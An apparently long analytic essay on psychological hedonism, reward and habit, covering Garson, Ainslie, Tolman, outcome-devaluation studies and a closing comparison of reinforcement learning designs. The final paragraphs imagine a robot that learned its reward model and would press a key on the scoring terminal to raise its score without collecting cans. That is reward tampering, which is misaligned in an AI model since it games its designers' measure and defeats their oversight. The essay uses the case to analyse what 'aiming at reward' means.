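The psychiatrist George Ainslie also thinks that reward selects people's goals. He argues that natural selection works too slowly to select these goals, so they must depend on patterns of reward (Ainslie, 2024). In *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward* (Ainslie, 2014), he treats mental processes as behaviours and holds that purposes compete with one another, with no inner self to coordinate them.

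Much of his theory is about timing. Under the usual formula for what he calls hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* has a present value of *A* / (1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and a person can have 50 now or 100 in three days. The larger reward is worth only 25 to her now, so she takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the two rewards were worth about 4.5 and 7.1, so she would have chosen the larger one, but her preference reverses as the smaller one gets close.

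Ainslie's *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) describes the result as limited warfare between a person's successive states of motivation. In the morning, someone who wants to stay sober has to find ways to block the preference she will have at night. In his 2024 paper, Ainslie adds that addictions and healthy choices bring reward in the same way and differ only in the reward's time course.

Ainslie and Garson both explain people's goals by selection, but the rewards in Ainslie's formula are still to come. An option wins because of the reward in prospect as well as the reward it has already brought. This gives his theory an element of hedonism of the future, though the prospect of reward can influence a person without her thinking of reward as her aim.

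Ainslie's concept of reward is also broader than pleasure. He suggests that painful thoughts hold people's attention because attending to them is quickly rewarding, even though it inhibits other rewards, and few people would call that kind of reward pleasure. Garson's claim is narrower, which makes it easier to refute and therefore more informative if true.

### Whether this is hedonism

Garson's theory does not obviously fit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula that only pleasure and pain move us. The brother's desire for his sister's health moves him, and pleasure explains only why he still has that desire.

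Garson replies that hedonism essentially makes our desires for other people's welfare depend on how they affect, or seem to affect, our own pleasure and pain. If someone broke that link, the desires would disappear. This is true of both his theory and the traditional one.

The reply mostly succeeds. On Garson's theory, pleasure determines which desires survive. Oxygen supports all desires alike, so the fact that people would lose their desires without it doesn't amount to a theory of motivation. The name "hedonism" also has a precedent in the "hedonism of the past" that McDougall and Troland described. It is misleading only if someone infers from it that everyone is selfish.

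Garson also sees it as a strength that his theory agrees with Butler that pleasure is usually a by-product and with Bentham that pleasure governs everything we do. This is weak support, because a theory can agree with two old intuitions and still be false.

Agreeing with Butler also creates a difficulty. LaFollette, like Butler, holds that people find things satisfying because they were already interested in them. If all the pleasure of getting something came from having wanted it, then any satisfied desire would bring pleasure in proportion to its strength. Pleasure could then do little to select among satisfied desires, since it would favour the ones that were already strong. Garson therefore needs pleasure to vary independently of desire, as it often does. A man who has longed for a promotion, for example, may get it, feel little pleasure, and lose interest in the next one. But the theory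 works best for pleasures that Butler's argument does not cover, which are those that don't come from satisfying an existing desire.

### What counts as pleasure

Another objection, which Garson credits to Armin Schulz, is that the theory might be trivial. If "pleasure" just means whatever strengthens ultimate desires, then it is true by definition that only pleasure strengthens them. Garson concedes that this has some merit, because he has no precise definition of pleasure and expects research to provide one. But he answers that something other than pleasure could conceivably strengthen a desire. For example, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge hypothesizes that repeated use of a drug makes a dopamine pathway in the brain oversensitive to the drug, so the addict keeps wanting it long after the pleasure has declined.

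This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, provided that researchers can identify pleasure without first checking what it strengthens. Garson mentions evidence that might help them do so, namely that "liking" depends on opioid and endocannabinoid receptors and "wanting" on dopamine. But his example also threatens the theory, because if Berridge's hypothesis is true of even some addicts, those addicts have a desire strengthened by something other than pleasure.

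Garson again points out that no one has documented a person who wants something without expecting to enjoy it at all, but that matters more for inferential hedonism. An addict could expect a little pleasure from a drug even if the oversensitive pathway accounts for most of the strength of his desire. So reinforcement hedonism might be easier to refute than Garson's remark suggests. Garson could reply that the addict enjoys thinking about the drug, but someone would have to show that this enjoyment, and not the pathway, keeps the desire strong.

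Food raises a similar problem. When someone eats sugar or fat, the gut sends reward signals to lower parts of the brain, and Carruthers counts these signals as unconscious pleasure. Suppose they make a man want a certain snack more, although he never feels them. This fits Garson's theory if the signals are pleasure, but if pleasure has to be felt, something else has strengthened the desire. Carruthers calls them pleasure because he thinks all pleasure carries information about what is good for the organism. Without some such reason, calling them "pleasure" would make Garson's theory true by relabelling.

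### Other things that could keep a desire alive

Garson thinks the strongest objection is probably to the claim that pleasure is the only reinforcer. A desire to help homeless people plausibly grows if helping is pleasant and shrinks if it is painful, but something else might also sustain it. Garson admits he cannot rule this out and calls it an empirical question. He adds that his theory keeps what is attractive in traditional hedonism and avoids its weaknesses. This may give hedonists a reason to switch to his theory, but it doesn't support the claim that only pleasure reinforces desires.

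His evidence does not fill the gap. He argues that pleasure's role in his theory fits the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson's account, in which pleasure adjusts the value of an animal's goals, but this makes pleasure one reinforcer, not necessarily the only one. He also argues that Sober and Wilson's evolutionary case for altruism cannot easily be used against his theory, but this only answers an objection.

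In *The Ways of Altruism* (2018), Piccinini and Schulz develop the most relevant alternative. They classify the desires behind helping by how they arise as well as by what they are about. They call altruism "nonclassical" when reward has reinforced a desire to help other people for those people's sake, which is close to what Garson describes. "Classical" altruism involves the same kind of desire, but from a source that did not evolve solely for the helper's own reproductive benefit, such as an inborn disposition to want to soothe a crying baby.

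Garson allows some of the desires that pleasure selects among to be innate, but he needs them to fade when pleasure does not support them. The crying baby is a problem for him because, if the disposition to soothe it is inborn, each bout of crying produces the urge again. A parent may feel that urge in the third week of colic, when soothing has brought no pleasure for days. Piccinini and Schulz also mention that someone who often helps another person might come to want to help that person just through practice, much as people acquire skills, though they do not insist that this ever happens.

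They give an evolutionary reason to expect desires of both kinds. Learning from reward is useful when the benefits of helping change between generations but stay fairly stable within a lifetime, as when social animals must learn which group members return favours. An inborn desire is better when helping is reliably beneficial, as with needy offspring. They do not regard the argument as conclusive, but if it is roughly right, there is no reason to expect pleasure to control every ultimate desire.

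Piccinini and Schulz also observe that reward can bring back a desire only if the desire has already occurred, so the first desire in any chain of rewards must have another source. Garson can accept this, since he does not claim that pleasure creates the first desires. But his theory then explains why people keep some desires and lose others, not why they had those desires to begin with.

*For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014) defends the more modest view that pleasure is normally a signal that helps us learn, including how to form and evaluate goals, rather than our goal. It adds that people achieve many goals without feeling any pleasure, especially when doing unpleasant duties. Garson can set some of these cases aside because the theory does not cover instrumental desires. For example, a man who fills in his tax return usually wants it done only to avoid a fine. Cases in which someone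 does a painful duty for its own sake are harder to set aside.

The modest position, that pleasure is only one of several things that sustain desires, is more plausible than Garson's. But it is not psychological hedonism, because on this view pleasure does not ultimately explain all human motivation.

### Pleasure as a side effect

Garson describes a discovery that would undermine his theory. Dopamine signals might indirectly cause pleasure and separately strengthen a desire, in which case the pleasure would make no difference to what a person wants next. Garson writes that some people believe this, but in 2016 he thought the evidence was not decisive because researchers still disagreed about the role of dopamine in learning.

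The 2024 review *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* follows earlier work in dividing reward into three separable but connected parts: the experience of pleasure or disgust, learning by reinforcement and association, and motivation. Because the parts are separable, the strengthening could sometimes happen without pleasure, as the objection requires. The division does not settle the matter, though, since the parts are also connected and pleasure may still contribute to the strengthening.

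To test whether pleasure strengthens desires, an experimenter would have to change the pleasure and nothing else. If a drug dulled people's enjoyment of food but they still came to want new dishes as quickly as before, then pleasure would not be what strengthens these desires, at least for food. If they stopped acquiring such desires, that would support Garson, but only if the experimenter could show that the drug had not also blocked whatever causes both the pleasure and the strengthening.

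## Do reinforced animals and people act for an outcome?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or the sight of the lever may trigger the movement. Thorndike's law fits both cases. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on a representation of its outcome and on how much the animal values that outcome at the time. A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers and that persists even when its outcome has lost its value. Hedonism of the future can be true only of creatures whose actions are goal-directed, but a creature with only habits could still fit hedonism of the past, so this is the first point on which experiments might separate the two.

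### Rats that learned a maze without food

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that rats learn what leads to what, and that reward mostly affects whether they use what they have learned. In 1930 he and C. H. Honzik reported an experiment in which three groups of hungry rats ran through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 on.

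The graph in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows that the rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while the rats that never found any kept making many. The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, from that day this group did as well as the rats that had eaten there every day.

The law of effect does not easily explain this. On day 11, a rat in the third group was still entering blind alleys before it reached the food. If the meal strengthened the turns the rat had just made, it strengthened wrong turns as well as right ones, and one meal should not have had as much effect as eleven. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout without any reward and began to use it when they had a reason to. He called this latent learning.

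The rats without food did improve a little, perhaps because getting out of the maze was a small reward. Even if this reward had been strengthening the right turns from the start, a defender of the law would still have to explain why the rats showed so little of their learning until they found food.

Hull and his colleague Kenneth Spence offered an explanation that did not assume the rat expects food. When a rat eats, it salivates, licks and chews. After it has eaten in the goal box, the sight of the box sets off fragments of this response before there is anything to eat, and in time, places earlier in the maze do too. Hull called these fragments fractional anticipatory goal responses. They produce sensations that excite the rat and can become cues to keep running.

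In Spence's version, the strength of a tendency to respond is *H* × (*D* + *K*), where *H* is the strength of the habit, *D* is a drive such as hunger, and *K* is the incentive that the anticipatory responses supply. Spence thought that *H* grows each time the animal makes the response, whether or not a reward follows. Suppose ten days of wandering have given a rat a habit of 0.6 for the correct turn at a junction and 0.5 for the wrong one. The correct turn could be stronger because the rat has to take it eventually on every run. If *D* is 1 and *K* is 0, the correct turn leads by only 0.1. If a meal then raises *K* to 2, the lead becomes 0.3, and the rat chooses correctly more often although its habits have not changed.

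This explains the result, but it requires the anticipatory responses to come before the action they are supposed to drive. Gaylord Ellison and Jerzy Konorski found in 1964 that salivation, one such response, need not come first. They trained dogs to press a panel during one signal, after which a second signal announced that food would follow shortly. The dogs pressed with little salivation during the first signal and salivated without pressing during the second. Hull's followers could reply that some other part of the eating response drove the pressing, but someone would still have to identify that part.

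Tolman and Honzik changed what the rats found in the maze itself, so the food could have affected both what the rats knew and how excited they were by the maze. A better test would change the food's value outside the maze, so that the rats couldn't learn of the change by running the maze.

### Making the reward worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson of Cambridge University ran a test of this kind, now known as outcome devaluation. Their 1981 paper, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then made each rat ill after it ate one of the foods, until it refused that food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no food. Rats that refused the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that refused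 the other food.

Both groups had been ill, so general sickness cannot explain the difference. Punishment cannot explain it either, because pressing never brought the rats the food after it had come to disgust them. Both groups also had the same history of pressing followed by food they liked, and according to the simplest form of the law of effect, only that history matters. The groups differed in how much they now valued the food that pressing used to bring.

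De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that an outcome's loss of value should directly affect a trained action only if the animal knows that the action brings the outcome and can judge the outcome by its current needs when deciding what to do.

Hull's fragments could still explain an experiment with one lever. The sight of the lever might have come to make the rat salivate for a certain food, and after the illness the same sight might make it feel slightly sick. Dickinson and his colleagues addressed this explanation in 1996 by training rats to push a single pole left for one food and right for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less often in the direction that used to bring it. They saw the same pole whichever way they pushed, so a feeling aroused by the pole could not have made them favor one direction.

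Adams found in 1982 that longer training can remove this sensitivity. Rats that had earned 100 sugar pellets pressed the lever less after he gave them an aversion to the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 and were given the same aversion pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. This is the standard evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. The rats' pressing was goal-directed before it became habitual, which is unexpected because Thorndike's cats were supposed to start with blind movements.

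Dickinson argued in 1985 that rats form habits when they stop experiencing a connection between how much they respond and how much food they get, so the amount of training may not itself be what matters. Early in training, a rat sometimes presses fast and sometimes hardly at all, and its food varies accordingly. Later it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer sees what happens when it stops. He found that rats also formed habits after limited training if the experimenter arranged a weak connection between pressing and food from the start. Experimenters often do this by making a reward available at intervals, so that rapid pressing earns little more than steady pressing.

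De Wit and colleagues cite a study in which rats remained goal-directed even after extensive training if they had a choice of two responses while learning. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also notes that the effect of overtraining on rats is not always replicated. An action that an animal has repeated many times is therefore not necessarily a habit.

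### Practice and habit in people

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reported the first experiment in which longer training appeared to make people insensitive to devaluation. Hungry volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons for M&Ms and corn chips, which they ate afterwards. A patterned image showed which snack they could earn, and a reward became available every ten seconds on average. One group had two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other had twelve over three days.

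The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In a three-minute test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it. The researchers analysed data from 31 people after excluding one outlier. The scans also showed activity increasing over training in an area that roughly corresponds to one rats need for habits.

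De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments and did not succeed in any of them.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How one outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
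| Coins that counted towards a prize | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| M&Ms and corn chips (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses in 1 day | About 8,600 presses in 3 days | People ate their fill of one snack |
| M&Ms and popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses in 1 day | About 11,400 presses in 3 days | People ate their fill of one snack |

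In all five, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, but longer training did not reliably weaken this effect. In the shock experiment, responses for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, and those for the other wrist by 2 per cent. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training. People with 48 trials per signal differed somewhat from people with 4, but those with 96 seemed, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with 48.

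Three days is a short time to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. In their Amsterdam experiment, people who trained longer were more likely to say they pressed without having to remember to. This suggests that an action can become more automatic in one sense while still depending on what the person wants.

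In 2022, Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated the snack experiment on a much larger scale in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, with 306 people in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv. The team included all three researchers from the original study. They found no significant effect of training duration in any of their five samples, but 212 of the 306 participants changed their behaviour little or not at all after eating their fill. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task may create habits so fast that most people have them after one day, leaving no room for further training to have an effect.

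*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. Someone who has just eaten a bowl of corn chips may still press for more because she can eat them tomorrow, because she thinks the task is to get a high score, or because she is bored. In each case she is acting for an outcome, and the experimenter has mistaken her goal-directed pressing for a habit.

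To rule this out, they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each of which added to the money that participants would receive. After one or three days of training, they announced that one kind of picture would now reduce the payment. Among the 107 students analysed, longer training again did not make people less sensitive to the change. This time 71 students clearly adjusted: 31 of the 55 who had trained for one day and 40 of the 52 who had trained for three. Most of those statistically classified as "insensitive" also adjusted to some extent. Some of them never pressed for the devalued picture during the test, but they had pressed for it so rarely beforehand that their pressing could hardly decrease.

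People who adjusted less tended to dislike the devalued outcome less. The correlation was 0.32 in the new study, and 0.20 and 0.28 when Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed data from Pool and colleagues and from a later replication inside a scanner. Correlations of this size leave much of the persistence unexplained. The new study also had no group that ate snacks, so the announcement itself may have made people think harder about what they were doing. But the study shows that persistence in a devaluation test is weak evidence for habit unless the experimenter has checked that each person stopped wanting the outcome.

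The other standard test of habit changes the connection between response and reward so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that this test does not detect the effect of long training in people either.

People do show habits when they have to respond quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, who taught people which of four responses to make to each of four signals, then changed the correct response for two of the signals. People who had practised for four days made the old responses more often than people who had practised for one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare. The practice had evidently left a habit that people could override if they had time. An ordinary three-minute test may therefore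 miss people's habits by giving them time to think.

Habits can also depend on place. De Wit and colleagues mention a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. These people could taste that the popcorn was stale, unlike the woman who only hears about the flour.

An action can depend on a representation of its outcome without being goal-directed, that is, without being done for the outcome's value. In another experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people could press one key for popcorn or another for M&Ms. A signal they had learned to associate with popcorn made them favour the popcorn key. Such signals have this effect even after an experimenter has devalued the snack, although the same people responded to devaluation when there was no signal. The signal presumably brings popcorn to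 mind and prompts the action that goes with it, whether or not the person wants popcorn.

### Habits that reward does not strengthen

In *Habits Without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argue that a habit grows each time the animal makes the response, whatever follows, and that reward does not strengthen it directly. In their theory, after each choice in a given situation, the strength of the chosen action moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and the strength of every other action moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. If the fraction is a tenth, an action that starts at 0 reaches 0.1 after one repetition, about 0.65 after ten and more than 0.99 after fifty.

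Reward matters in a separate, goal-directed process of the theory, which learns which outcomes follow from which actions and how much the animal values them. A third process sets the weight given to goals and to habits. Goals get more weight if the animal's actions strongly affect what it receives, and habits get more weight as they grow stronger. A rat first presses the lever because it wants the food, and its pressing builds a habit that can eventually persist after it stops wanting the food. This fits both Adams's result and Dickinson's point about weak connections between response and reward.

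The theory also answers Thorndike's argument that repetition alone would strengthen an animal's mistakes. If the animal can learn which movement works and choose it for that reason, it will soon repeat that movement most.

There is some direct evidence that repetition has an effect. Nebe, Giesen and colleagues had 220 people practise a task designed around this kind of theory for five consecutive days. The more often people had chosen an option in training, the more likely they were to choose it in the final test, and the faster they responded. This shows that frequency matters, but reward could still have its own effect. Thorndike's line-drawing experiment is evidence against an effect of repetition, because repetition without feedback did not strengthen people's usual responses.

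If Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig are right, pleasure contributes to a habit only by giving the animal a reason to repeat an action, much as Mill thought. A child who practises scales every day only because her father insists should then form as strong a habit as one who loves the piano. Earlier pleasure would still have led to many habits, but not all, so hedonism of the past would be false as a general account of how habits form.

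### Chimpanzees and tokens

Researchers can use tokens to study in animals the first stage of Mill's account of money, in which people want money only for what it buys. In *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936), J. B. Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that gave them grapes. They then learned to lift a weighted lever to earn chips, and would work for chips they could not spend until later.

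Wolfe made a blue chip worth two grapes, a white chip worth one and a brass chip worth nothing. The chimpanzees came to prefer blue to white and white to brass. When some chips bought food and others bought water, they tended to take food chips when hungry and water chips when thirsty. This works rather like a devaluation test, since the appeal of a chip depended on the animal's present need for what it bought. In this respect the chimpanzees resembled the young clerk in his first job.

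The experiments with brass chips do not show what would happen to a miser, because the chips had not bought grapes for years and then stopped buying them. To test this, an experimenter would have to switch off the machine and see whether the chimpanzees still worked for chips. Experiments on other animals suggest that they would eventually stop, since a signal an animal has learned to connect with food generally loses its power to reward once food no longer follows. This may take some time, and a chimpanzee that collects chips for another day may just not have realised that the machine no longer works.

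Skinner thought that money could keep its power to reinforce behavior without the things it buys, and he mentioned the miser, who may starve rather than part with it. The best animal example comes from Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner's who trained animals for shows and advertisements. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes a raccoon that had learned to put a coin in a box for food. When they gave it two coins, it held on to them and rubbed them together for up to several minutes, although this delayed its meal.

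The raccoon that looked like a miser was probably treating the coins as food. Raccoons rub and wash things they are about to eat, and the Brelands thought that this inborn feeding behaviour had replaced the behaviour they had rewarded. If so, the coins set off a feeding response, and the raccoon may not have wanted them for themselves.

The pictures of gold bars that students earned were also tokens, and most students worked much less for a picture once it cost them money, even after three days of earning pictures. These experiments don't refute Mill, who described a change that takes years and happens only to some people. But they provide no clear case of an animal or a person still wanting a token for its own sake after it can no longer buy anything.

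### Why a rat has to taste the sugar water again

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found in 1991 that illness after eating a food does not always make a rat work less for it. Hungry rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session, and the experimenters made some of them ill straight afterwards. Rats normally reject a new taste if they became ill after first trying it. But when the rats that had been ill could press the lever again, this time without getting sugar water, they pressed as much as rats that had no aversion. They pressed less only if they had drunk some of the sugar water between the two sessions, away from the lever.

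Dickinson illustrated this with a story about himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much red wine and was sick. The next day he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He didn't find out that it disgusted him until he tasted it, and after that he stopped looking for it.

The rats in Adams and Dickinson's earlier work did not need a separate tasting, because they had been ill after eating the food more than once. From the second time on, they already had an aversion to the food when they tasted it, so they could find out that they no longer liked it.

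Animals also have to learn what a drink is worth when their needs increase. In one experiment, rats learned two actions, each of which brought a different drink, and tasted one of the drinks while they were very thirsty. When they were very thirsty again and chose between the actions, they favoured the one that had brought that drink. Dickinson and Balleine call this kind of discovery incentive learning.

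Their explanation, the "hedonic interface" theory, is that two systems in the animal do not communicate directly. One consists of bodily reactions, such as thirst and the connection between a taste and nausea. The other represents actions and outcomes, and uses these representations to choose what to do. The illness changes how the rat's body will react to sugar water, but not how much the rat values sugar water as a goal. When the rat drinks sugar water again, it feels disgust, which lowers that value. A pleasant taste raises the value in the same way. Garson cites this account in support of his own theory.

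If the feeling causes the change in value, weakening the feeling should reduce the change. Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague tested this in 1995. They made rats ill after two different drinks, then let them taste each drink again, one under a drug that prevents nausea. In a later test, the rats worked more for the drink they had tasted under the drug. This is good evidence that something in the experience of tasting matters. It does not prove that the rats felt anything, because the drug could have blocked a bodily signal that never reached awareness.

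On this theory, pleasure sets the value of a goal, which can then guide actions the animal has not yet tried, so pleasure does more than stamp in a movement. But the value comes from past pleasure. If a rat works for sugar water that it would now find disgusting, it does so because it still values sugar water as it did when it last enjoyed it.

### Wanting food and wanting pleasure

A hedonist of the future can explain the same experiment by saying that the rat presses because it expects the sugar water to taste good. The illness has made this expectation false, but the rat does not know that until it drinks again. It then expects disgust and stops pressing. Dickinson and Balleine think the rat wants sugar water because it has enjoyed drinking it, whereas the hedonist thinks it wants the enjoyment. Both predict that the rat will stop pressing after it has tasted the drink again.

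In people, words might help to separate the two. Suppose a doctor had told Dickinson at breakfast that he would now find watermelon disgusting, and he had believed her. If he wanted only pleasure, we would expect him to have stayed at his hotel. If the watermelon could lose its value only when he tasted it, we would expect him still to have felt some pull towards the fruit stall, as people sometimes do towards a food that they know will disappoint them. Even then he might have stayed in, because people can reason about their own reactions and plan around them. It is much less clear that a rat can represent its own future pleasure.

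Devaluation also does not show that an animal wants food as a means to pleasure. A rat that is full of pellets but still works for sugar water is not after just any food. It may want that particular taste, or it may want pleasure and now get it only from sugar water. To tell which, an experimenter would have to use the test that Duncker took from Kant and offer the rat an equal pleasure from a different source. But the experimenter would need to know that the two pleasures were equal, and the usual way to find out is to see which one the rat prefers. A rat that preferred sugar water for its own sake would look exactly like one that expected more pleasure from it.

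## What reinforcement learning algorithms do with reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving a score for them, called a reward. Nobody has to assume that the program feels the reward. A programmer can print out every number that a simple learning program stores, whereas nobody can look inside a rat to see whether it expects pleasure or just sugar water. Researchers often describe reinforcement learning programs as trying to get as much reward as possible. This description, which resembles hedonism of the future with a number in place of pleasure, is close to the truth for some designs but misleading for others.

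### From matchboxes to learning algorithms

In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a computing machine. Whenever the machine's instructions did not specify what to do next, it would choose at random and record the choice provisionally. A pain signal would cancel all the provisional records, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent.

In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie described a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. An operator chose each of the machine's moves by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator rewarded the machine by adding beads to the boxes it had used, or punished it by taking some out. Moves that led to wins became more likely in the same positions, consistent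 with Thorndike's law, although nothing in the boxes represented winning.

In the 1970s, most researchers were working on programs that learn from a teacher who supplies the right answers. Harry Klopf complained that this left out the "hedonic" side of behaviour, the drive to get something from the environment. He conjectured that single neurons are hedonists that adjust their connections to get more rewarding input and less punishing input, much as Thorndike had written of an instinct of the neurones. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto took up Klopf's ideas and developed much of modern reinforcement learning.

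Reinforcement learning algorithms resemble Thorndike's account of how his cats learned. The program tries several actions, compares the results, and links the successful actions to the situations in which they succeeded. Many algorithms also keep an "eligibility trace", a record of recent choices that fades with time, so that a late reward can still affect whether the program repeats the choices that led to it. Thorndike and Hull had assumed a similar trace in the nervous system.

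### One robot and three designs

Suppose an office robot collects empty cans. Each morning it goes to either the left room or the right room, and a scoring program records a reward of 1 if the robot brings back a can and 0 if it doesn't. On the first morning it happens to go left and finds a can. That night a caretaker moves all the cans to the right room, and the left room stays empty. The robot's next choice depends on its design.

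A **policy-gradient learner** adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, without estimating how much reward each action will bring. This robot stores a score for each room. If the left score exceeds the right score by *d*, it goes left with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)). After each trip the scores change by

step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

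The baseline is a number to compare the reward with. The gradient measures how quickly the logarithm of the probability of the robot's choice changes as each score rises. With two rooms, it is 1 − *p* for the room the robot chose and −(1 − *p*) for the other room, where *p* is the probability the robot had of making that choice.

Both scores start at 0, so *p* is 0.5. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, the left score rises to 0.5 and the right score falls to −0.5. The scores now differ by 1, which raises the probability of going left from 0.5 to about 0.73.

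The next morning the robot will probably go left again and find nothing. The reward is 0, so the product is 0 and the scores don't change. Even a hundred empty trips to the left would leave the probability of going left at 0.73. Only a trip to the right could change it, and finding one can there would cut it to about 0.39.

Designers often avoid this by using the average of earlier rewards as the baseline. After the first can, the average is 1, so an empty trip counts as −1 and lowers the probability of going left from 0.73 to about 0.61.

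A **value learner** stores an estimate of the reward that each room will bring, and goes to the room with the higher estimate. After a trip it corrects the estimate for the room it visited:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

With a step size of 0.5, the first can raises the left estimate from 0 to 0.5. One empty trip lowers it to 0.25, and another to 0.125. But the right estimate is still 0, so the robot would keep going left forever if it always followed its estimates. Designers usually make the program choose at random now and then. The first random trip to the right raises the right estimate to 0.5, so the robot starts going right.

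A **planner** stores a model of what each action leads to and how much reward each result brings, and it compares its options before it sets out. Going left leads to a can, which is worth 1, and going right leads to nothing, which is worth 0. If the caretaker reports that he has moved the cans, and the robot updates its model, it goes right that same morning without first making an empty trip. It would respond just as quickly if its owners told it that bottles now counted and cans didn't. But a planner relies on its model being accurate, so if nobody tells it that the cans have moved, it too will set off for the empty room.

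Outcome devaluation tests for this difference in animals. Many neuroscientists treat value learners as models of habit and planners as models of goal-directed action. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals have both kinds of process and follow whichever is more reliable at the time. A planner can make good choices after little experience by combining a few short-term predictions, but it makes mistakes when its model is inaccurate or its calculations are approximate. With enough experience, the value learner's stored estimates become more reliable, which would explain why practice sometimes turns a rat's goal-directed action into a habit. In this proposal reward shapes habits directly, whereas Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig think that habits form through repetition.

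### Does the mathematics make reward an aim?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes Sutton and Barto's description of such a program as constantly trying to get more reward. The best argument for describing the policy-gradient learner this way is a theorem showing that, on average, its updates move the scores in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

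On the robot's first morning, for example, its expected reward is 0.5, because it has an even chance of going to the room with the can. A small rise in the left score raises the expected reward at a rate of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25. Half the time the robot goes left and the left score rises by 0.5. The other half it goes right, gets nothing, and the score does not change, so the average change is also 0.25.

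This is a fact about training. When the robot chooses a room, it uses only the difference between two scores, and neither score is an estimate of reward. Adding 1,000 to both would not change its behaviour, which would be odd if they were forecasts of reward. The robot would also behave the same way if it had never had a reward and a programmer had typed in 0.5 and −0.5 by hand. It is not trying to get reward, so a hedonism of the past, with reward in place of pleasure, fully explains its behaviour.

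The value learner's estimates are more plausibly about the future. If the left room held a can on 70 mornings out of 100, and the step size were small, the estimate would settle near 0.7 and stay there however many trips the robot made, whereas a habit that grew with repetition would keep getting stronger. The robot also acts on its estimates, going left because the estimate for the left room is higher.

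But the robot predicts only how much reward will come, not what will bring it. Nothing in the value learner represents a can. If the caretaker announces that he has moved the cans, the estimate of 0.5 stays the same, so by the psychologists' definition this robot acts from habit. One could still say it aims at reward, but only in a limited sense, because it can pursue reward only through actions it has tried or ones that resemble them. It would not work out for itself that tampering with the scoring program could raise its score.

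Value learners can also learn from events that merely predict reward. The method is called temporal-difference learning, and it corrects the value of a situation by using the value of the situation that follows:

error = reward + value of the next situation − value of the present situation

Suppose Mill's young clerk gets a reward of 1 from a hot dinner and learns with a step size of 0.5. The first time he spends a coin on dinner, the value of having a coin rises from 0 to 0.5. On the next payday, opening his wage envelope leads to having a coin, so the value of the envelope rises to 0.25, although the envelope itself brings no reward. This is how a means can acquire a value of its own in such a system. But if shops stop taking coins, the value of a coin falls to 0.25, then 0.125, and continues towards 0 as he tries to spend them. A learner of this kind would therefore not remain a miser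 for long after money stopped buying anything.

### Wanting cans and wanting the number

The planner does look ahead, so it makes sense to ask what it is trying to achieve. Suppose the scoring program runs on a terminal in the corridor, and the robot could add 1 to its score by pressing a key there, without collecting a can. Whether it should press the key, by its own standards, depends on how its reward model works.

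If the designers wrote the model themselves, it may assign 1 to every can the robot brings back. When this robot considers pressing the key, it predicts that no can will result and gives the plan a value of 0. In its calculations, "maximising reward" just means ranking plans by how many cans they produce. Supposing that the robot wants cans would be a good way to predict its behaviour.

A robot might instead have learned its reward model by predicting the numbers that the scoring program records. If its predictions about the key are accurate, it will expect a 1 for almost no effort and head for the terminal. This robot aims at reward. Its behaviour might not have set it apart before it found out about the key, because until then every 1 had come with a can.

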